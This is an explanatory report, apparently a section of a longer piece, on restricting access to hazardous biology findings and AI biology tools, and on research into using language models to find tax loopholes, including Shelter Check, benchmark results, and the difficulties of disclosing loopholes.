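Microsoft believes that *Science* was the first leading journal to formally endorse this kind of tiered access. In October 2025, Alexanian said that IBBIS was already talking with other researchers about handling their data the same way. It is unclear whether those talks had led to a second paper by late 2026. The journal's acceptance of tiered access for one paper also doesn't commit it or other journals to accept it for others.

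Vetting has spread more clearly to AI tools for biology. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organizations to apply to use OpenAI's models for legitimate life-science work. Biohub, which offers its own biology models, vets researchers who want to work with restricted keywords or sequences and warns that a review may take up to 30 days (Biohub's *Request for Research Access*). Unlike the IBBIS program, which controls who may see the unpublished part of a study, these programs control who may use a tool.

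Other proposals would extend vetting to biological AI tools and pathogen data. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, from January 2026, recommends matching the checks on users to the risk of each tool. A proposal in *Science* would create tiers of access to pathogen data. Both would leave most tools and data open, according to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026). Jaime Yassif, a biosecurity specialist, wrote for NTI in 2026 that a growing number of leading experts wanted safeguards on high-risk data, but a platform to demonstrate the idea was still only planned.

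A research institution also has to recognize that a finding is hazardous before it can ask anyone to restrict access to it. According to a RAND working paper from October 2025, many institutions have no systematic way to decide whether to disclose hazardous findings. The paper includes a two-part assessment to help them. Microsoft's researchers could consult the White House and their company's security chiefs, but a small university laboratory that found the next weakness in DNA screening would have a much harder time getting such advice.

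## Beyond software: AI and tax loopholes

Tax advisers search the law for weaknesses much as hackers search code, and wealthy clients pay them well for what they find. In 2022 three researchers proposed Shelter Check, an AI tool that would let governments find tax-avoidance strategies before advisers do. The tool does not seem to have been built yet. But in 2025 the same researchers reported that an OpenAI model had devised a tax strategy that appeared to be new, though they think it would probably fail in court.

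### Laws as code

A loophole is a way of using rules that their wording allows but their makers did not intend. Suppose a café gives customers one stamp per purchase and a free lunch after ten stamps. A student buys ten mints, pays for each one separately and claims her lunch. She hasn't lied or stolen anything. The owner's rule allowed this because it set no minimum purchase.

Two rules that are harmless separately can also create a loophole together. If the café refunds any unopened item, the student can return the mints and get lunch for free. Whoever wrote the refund rule may never have thought about the stamps.

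Bruce Schneier, the security expert who criticized Project Glasswing, compared the tax code to software in the Belfer Center's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021). The tax code takes a year's financial information as input and outputs the tax owed. Like any long program, it has bugs, some of which people can exploit. He developed the idea in his 2023 book *A Hacker's Mind*. In his announcement of the book, *New Book*, he calls loopholes the tax code's vulnerabilities and avoidance strategies its exploits, and applies the same idea to elections, sports and financial markets. He expected AI to find new loopholes first in finance, because financial rules are the easiest to put into a form a computer can use.

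Some bugs in tax law can't be exploited. A mistake in the 2017 US tax law gave some bereaved military families unexpected bills of $10,000 or more, but nobody could use it to pay less. Other gaps are in the law on purpose because lobbyists got them written in. Searching for those adds little, since the people who asked for them already know about them.

Schneier worried that AI might find hundreds or thousands of loopholes, far faster than any legislature could close them. He thought ambiguous legal language would slow this down, because somebody would first have to translate the law into precise rules. Language models have weakened that defense because they can work directly from the text. Schneier also expected defenders to win in the long run by testing each bill before it passed, which would leave old laws as the main danger. In *AIs Hacking the Law*, Schneier (2026) described AI searches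 of the law as "Still in its early stages, but definitely something that's coming." Shapiro (2026), in *Posting Through the Singularity*, argues that machines can find loopholes before lawyers do.

### The Shelter Check proposal

In 1998 an American appeals court ended a tax opinion with a two-paragraph check that it had not accidentally approved an exotic tax shelter. The check covered only a few possibilities. *Shelter Check* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2022) proposes software that would let a judge's clerk upload a draft opinion and compare it with the rest of tax law. Congressional staff could do the same with a bill, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, with a draft ruling.

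The software would search the text of the law, trying combinations of facts and rules to see whether any of them reduced somebody's tax. In 2022 that text consisted of 1.7 million words of tax code, 11.4 million words of regulations, and about 131,000 rulings, letters, memoranda and court decisions. Most AI work on tax looks for odd patterns in tax returns, which can reveal a strategy only after people have used it. Outside researchers could also help search the law, because it is public and tax returns are confidential.

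Checking a new law for loopholes is much easier than searching all the old ones. Suppose there are 100,000 existing rules and rulings, and every strategy combines two of them. Checking a new rule against them takes 100,000 comparisons. Checking every pair of existing ones takes 100,000 × 99,999 ÷ 2, or about 5 billion, and if strategies combined three, checking every set would take about 167 trillion. The researchers expected shortcuts to reduce the work, but the difference supports Schneier's view that new laws will be easier to defend than old ones.

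Tax lawyers would review whatever the software found, because a strategy may break another law or make no commercial sense. If a strategy looked like a real threat to revenue, the IRS could require taxpayers to report using it or revoke the ruling behind it. Alternatively, the government could amend the regulations, or Congress could amend the tax code.

Blair-Stanek and colleagues preferred many false alarms to a few missed strategies, reasoning that lawyers are good at rejecting bad ideas but poor at foreseeing new ones. That was reasonable in 2022, but curl's maintainers have since learned how quickly plausible false reports can overwhelm the people who check them. Checking false alarms about tax strategies would also be expensive, because many specialized tax lawyers charge more than $1,000 an hour.

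The best argument for searching old law is that a loophole can go unnoticed for a long time. In 1974 the IRS issued a ruling that seemed unfavorable to taxpayers. A large accounting firm later combined it with another part of the law to save its clients tax, and the IRS revoked the ruling in 2006. Taxpayers also combined two tax breaks that Congress had created more than two decades apart, and an appeals court allowed the combination in 2017. The researchers chose these examples knowing what lawyers had already found, so it is unknown whether software would have flagged the loopholes in time.

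In 2022 the researchers said they were years away from a working tool, and they feared that a big accounting or law firm would build one first. They wanted the government to immediately require taxpayers to report any strategy found with AI tools that the public couldn't use. The exemption for public tools makes less sense now, because anyone can pay for a model capable of attempting this work.

### How well models handle tax law

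Early models were poor at it. In 2023 OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4 on a tax problem from the same researchers' collection of 376 cases, and GPT-4 got the answer wrong (*OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (2023)).

The most relevant tests since then are in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025), by Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme. They reconstructed 36 known tax strategies, 29 of them from the IRS's public list of abusive schemes. Each reconstruction took an expert at least nine hours. They then sabotaged a copy of each by changing one step so that the strategy could not work. They asked four models whether each version was "viable", meaning it had at least a reasonable legal basis. A competent tax lawyer would have rejected all the sabotaged versions.

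| Model | Known strategies judged viable (of 36) | Sabotaged strategies judged viable (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 35 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 | 36 | 31 |

A model could get the excellent scores on the known strategies by agreeing with almost everything, as Llama did. When asked whether a strategy was legally correct, the other three models rejected every sabotaged version. That result means little, because the researchers had kept rewriting the sabotaged steps until those models rejected them.

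The models did worse when they had to invent something. Given a strategy with one step missing, the best model supplied the right step slightly more than half the time. In a separate test, two models from 2024 had to devise whole strategies from the relevant laws and a taxpayer's circumstances and goals. An expert judged that 11 of the 36 strategies from OpenAI's o1-preview would work, and 7 of the 36 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

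One of those 11 was the apparently new strategy. The researchers searched court decisions and IRS documents without finding it, although some adviser may have thought of it and kept quiet. The strategy had received full marks, yet in November 2025 the same researchers called it "probably a loser in court", according to TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026). The two judgments may be compatible, because the marks depended on the legal texts supplied to the model and a court could consider others. The researchers also thought that anyone using the strategy would probably have to report it, so it posed little danger to the Treasury.

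There is little evidence here, all of it from one team and about American law, and the grades depend on legal judgments that other experts could dispute. The models tested are also old. Current ones would almost certainly do better, but nobody seems to have repeated the tests and published the results.

Other researchers have tried translating the law into formal rules that a computer can check. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) found that GPT-4o struggled to detect a known inconsistency in the US tax code without an expert's guidance, and that formal rules were more reliable. In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025), Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles describe a prototype in which simulated taxpayers search a formal version of the law for profitable sequences of actions. Translation is expensive, though, and would have to cover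 far more rules before such a tool could search a real tax code.

Work from 2026 points to steady but incomplete progress. *SteuerLLM* (2026) tested models on real German university tax law exams and found that specialized training and design mattered more than size. *Solving versus Verifying* (September 2026) concludes from earlier work that models are accurate enough for people to discuss deploying them, but still have gaps in their reasoning.

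The most recent search covered German law in general. In *Legal exploits may emerge at scale*, Ringe and Folkerts (2026) report that language models helped them find "a substantial number" of flaws that, to their knowledge, nobody had recorded. They published only flaws they thought nobody could use to do serious harm. Their examples are regulations with provisions that may be void because the government did not cite the legal authority for them, as Germany's constitution requires. A reader can check such a flaw by comparing the citation with the statute, which is much easier than judging a tax strategy, so this search is weaker evidence that AI can find tax loopholes.

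### Proving and repairing a loophole

A suspected tax loophole can't be tested the way a suspected software flaw often can, by running the program and seeing whether it crashes. A taxpayer uses the strategy, files a return and hopes the IRS doesn't audit it. If the IRS does, a court may decide years later whether the strategy is legal, and until then even good lawyers may disagree.

Judges also give the law a defense that software lacks. A computer carries out whatever its code permits, but the café owner can tell the student that ten mints are obviously one purchase. Ringe and Folkerts write that courts neutralize most legal exploits this way. This makes loopholes less dangerous but harder to search for, because a searcher can't easily predict which of a hundred candidates a judge would allow.

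People may not agree that a tax loophole is a flaw. Nobody argued that strangers should be able to take over PHP servers, but the IRS thought combining the two tax breaks was an abuse, while the appeals court pointed out that Congress had explicitly enacted both. Taxpayers who save money through a loophole can say that the law is working as written and lobby to keep it. Schneier conceded that finding the flaws in a bill would make them part of the public debate but wouldn't guarantee that anyone fixed them.

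How long a repair takes depends on who has to make it. When the 2017 tax law capped a deduction, some people tried to avoid the cap by paying a bill early, but the IRS ruled before the end of the year that this mostly wasn't allowed. Congress took two years to correct the mistake that had hit military families, though hardly anyone defended it. (Schneier wrote in 2021 that it was still uncorrected, but Congress had repealed the provision in December 2019.) A profitable loophole with powerful defenders can last much longer.

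Legal repairs have an advantage over software patches because nobody has to install them. Hundreds of thousands of servers still run versions of PHP too old to receive fixes, but a change in the tax code applies to everyone it covers as soon as it takes effect.

Disclosing tax loopholes is difficult because they are slow to close. Blair-Stanek and colleagues shared all 36 known strategies with IRS researchers but published only five. They withheld the rest partly to keep them out of future models' training data and partly to keep them from people who want to use AI to help taxpayers avoid tax. Yet they published the new strategy in full, and it was the one the IRS was least likely to know about. This was defensible because the strategy would probably fail. Publishing one that would succeed could cost the government a lot of money before Congress acted, and a 90-day disclosure deadline like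 those used in software would be far too short.

Some legal flaws could do damage before any court or legislature could respond. *Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents* (Diakopoulos, 2026) describes work by Sadler and Sherburn on newly discovered legal flaws that take effect immediately, harm society significantly and take a long time to correct. Few tax loopholes would fit this description, because most reduce revenue gradually.

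### What tax authorities already do

Tax authorities already have a way to learn about new schemes. American taxpayers must tell the IRS if they use a strategy on its list of known schemes. They must also report some arrangements because of how an adviser sold them, for instance by insisting on confidentiality or promising to refund part of the fee if the IRS successfully challenged the arrangement. The second requirement can expose a scheme that nobody at the IRS has thought of. The IRS can then issue rules against it or challenge it in court.

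This is a strong reply to the case for Shelter Check. Disclosure rules direct attention to strategies people actually use, while an AI search might produce thousands that no client would want. The existing system also supplied most of the examples the researchers used to test their models.

Its weakness is that it starts late. By the time the IRS hears about a scheme, people have already used it, and the IRS can't defeat a strategy in court if the law allows it. In September 2026, *Tax-slashing strategy popularized by largest hedge fund faces IRS crackdown* (Natarajan, 2026) reported signs of a clampdown on a strategy that the hedge fund AQR had already made popular with wealthy people. An earlier warning would have helped only if officials had been willing to act on it, and Britain's pandemic planning suggests they aren't always willing.

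The possible savings are uncertain too. Blair-Stanek and colleagues write that tax-minimization schemes cost the US government more than $600 billion a year, but the figure they cite is the IRS's estimate of the tax gap, which is all tax owed but not paid on time. It includes tax unpaid because of mistakes and fraud, and excludes legal avoidance.

No government seems to have announced that it uses AI to search its tax law for loopholes. According to *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* (2025), the IRS had 68 AI-related modernization projects, including 27 for enforcement that aimed to find discrepancies in tax returns more efficiently. The US government has funded the Shelter Check research through the National Science Foundation. In Germany, the TUM Legal Tech Group, which works with federal and state ministries, lists a project on AI-supported drafting of tax law. Such a project could eventually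 include a check for loopholes, though drafting a law is a different task from searching it for weaknesses.

A tax authority might be running such a search secretly, to avoid alerting advisers to what it finds. An accounting firm with a working tool would have even more reason to keep quiet, because a strategy becomes worthless to its clients once the government closes the loophole.
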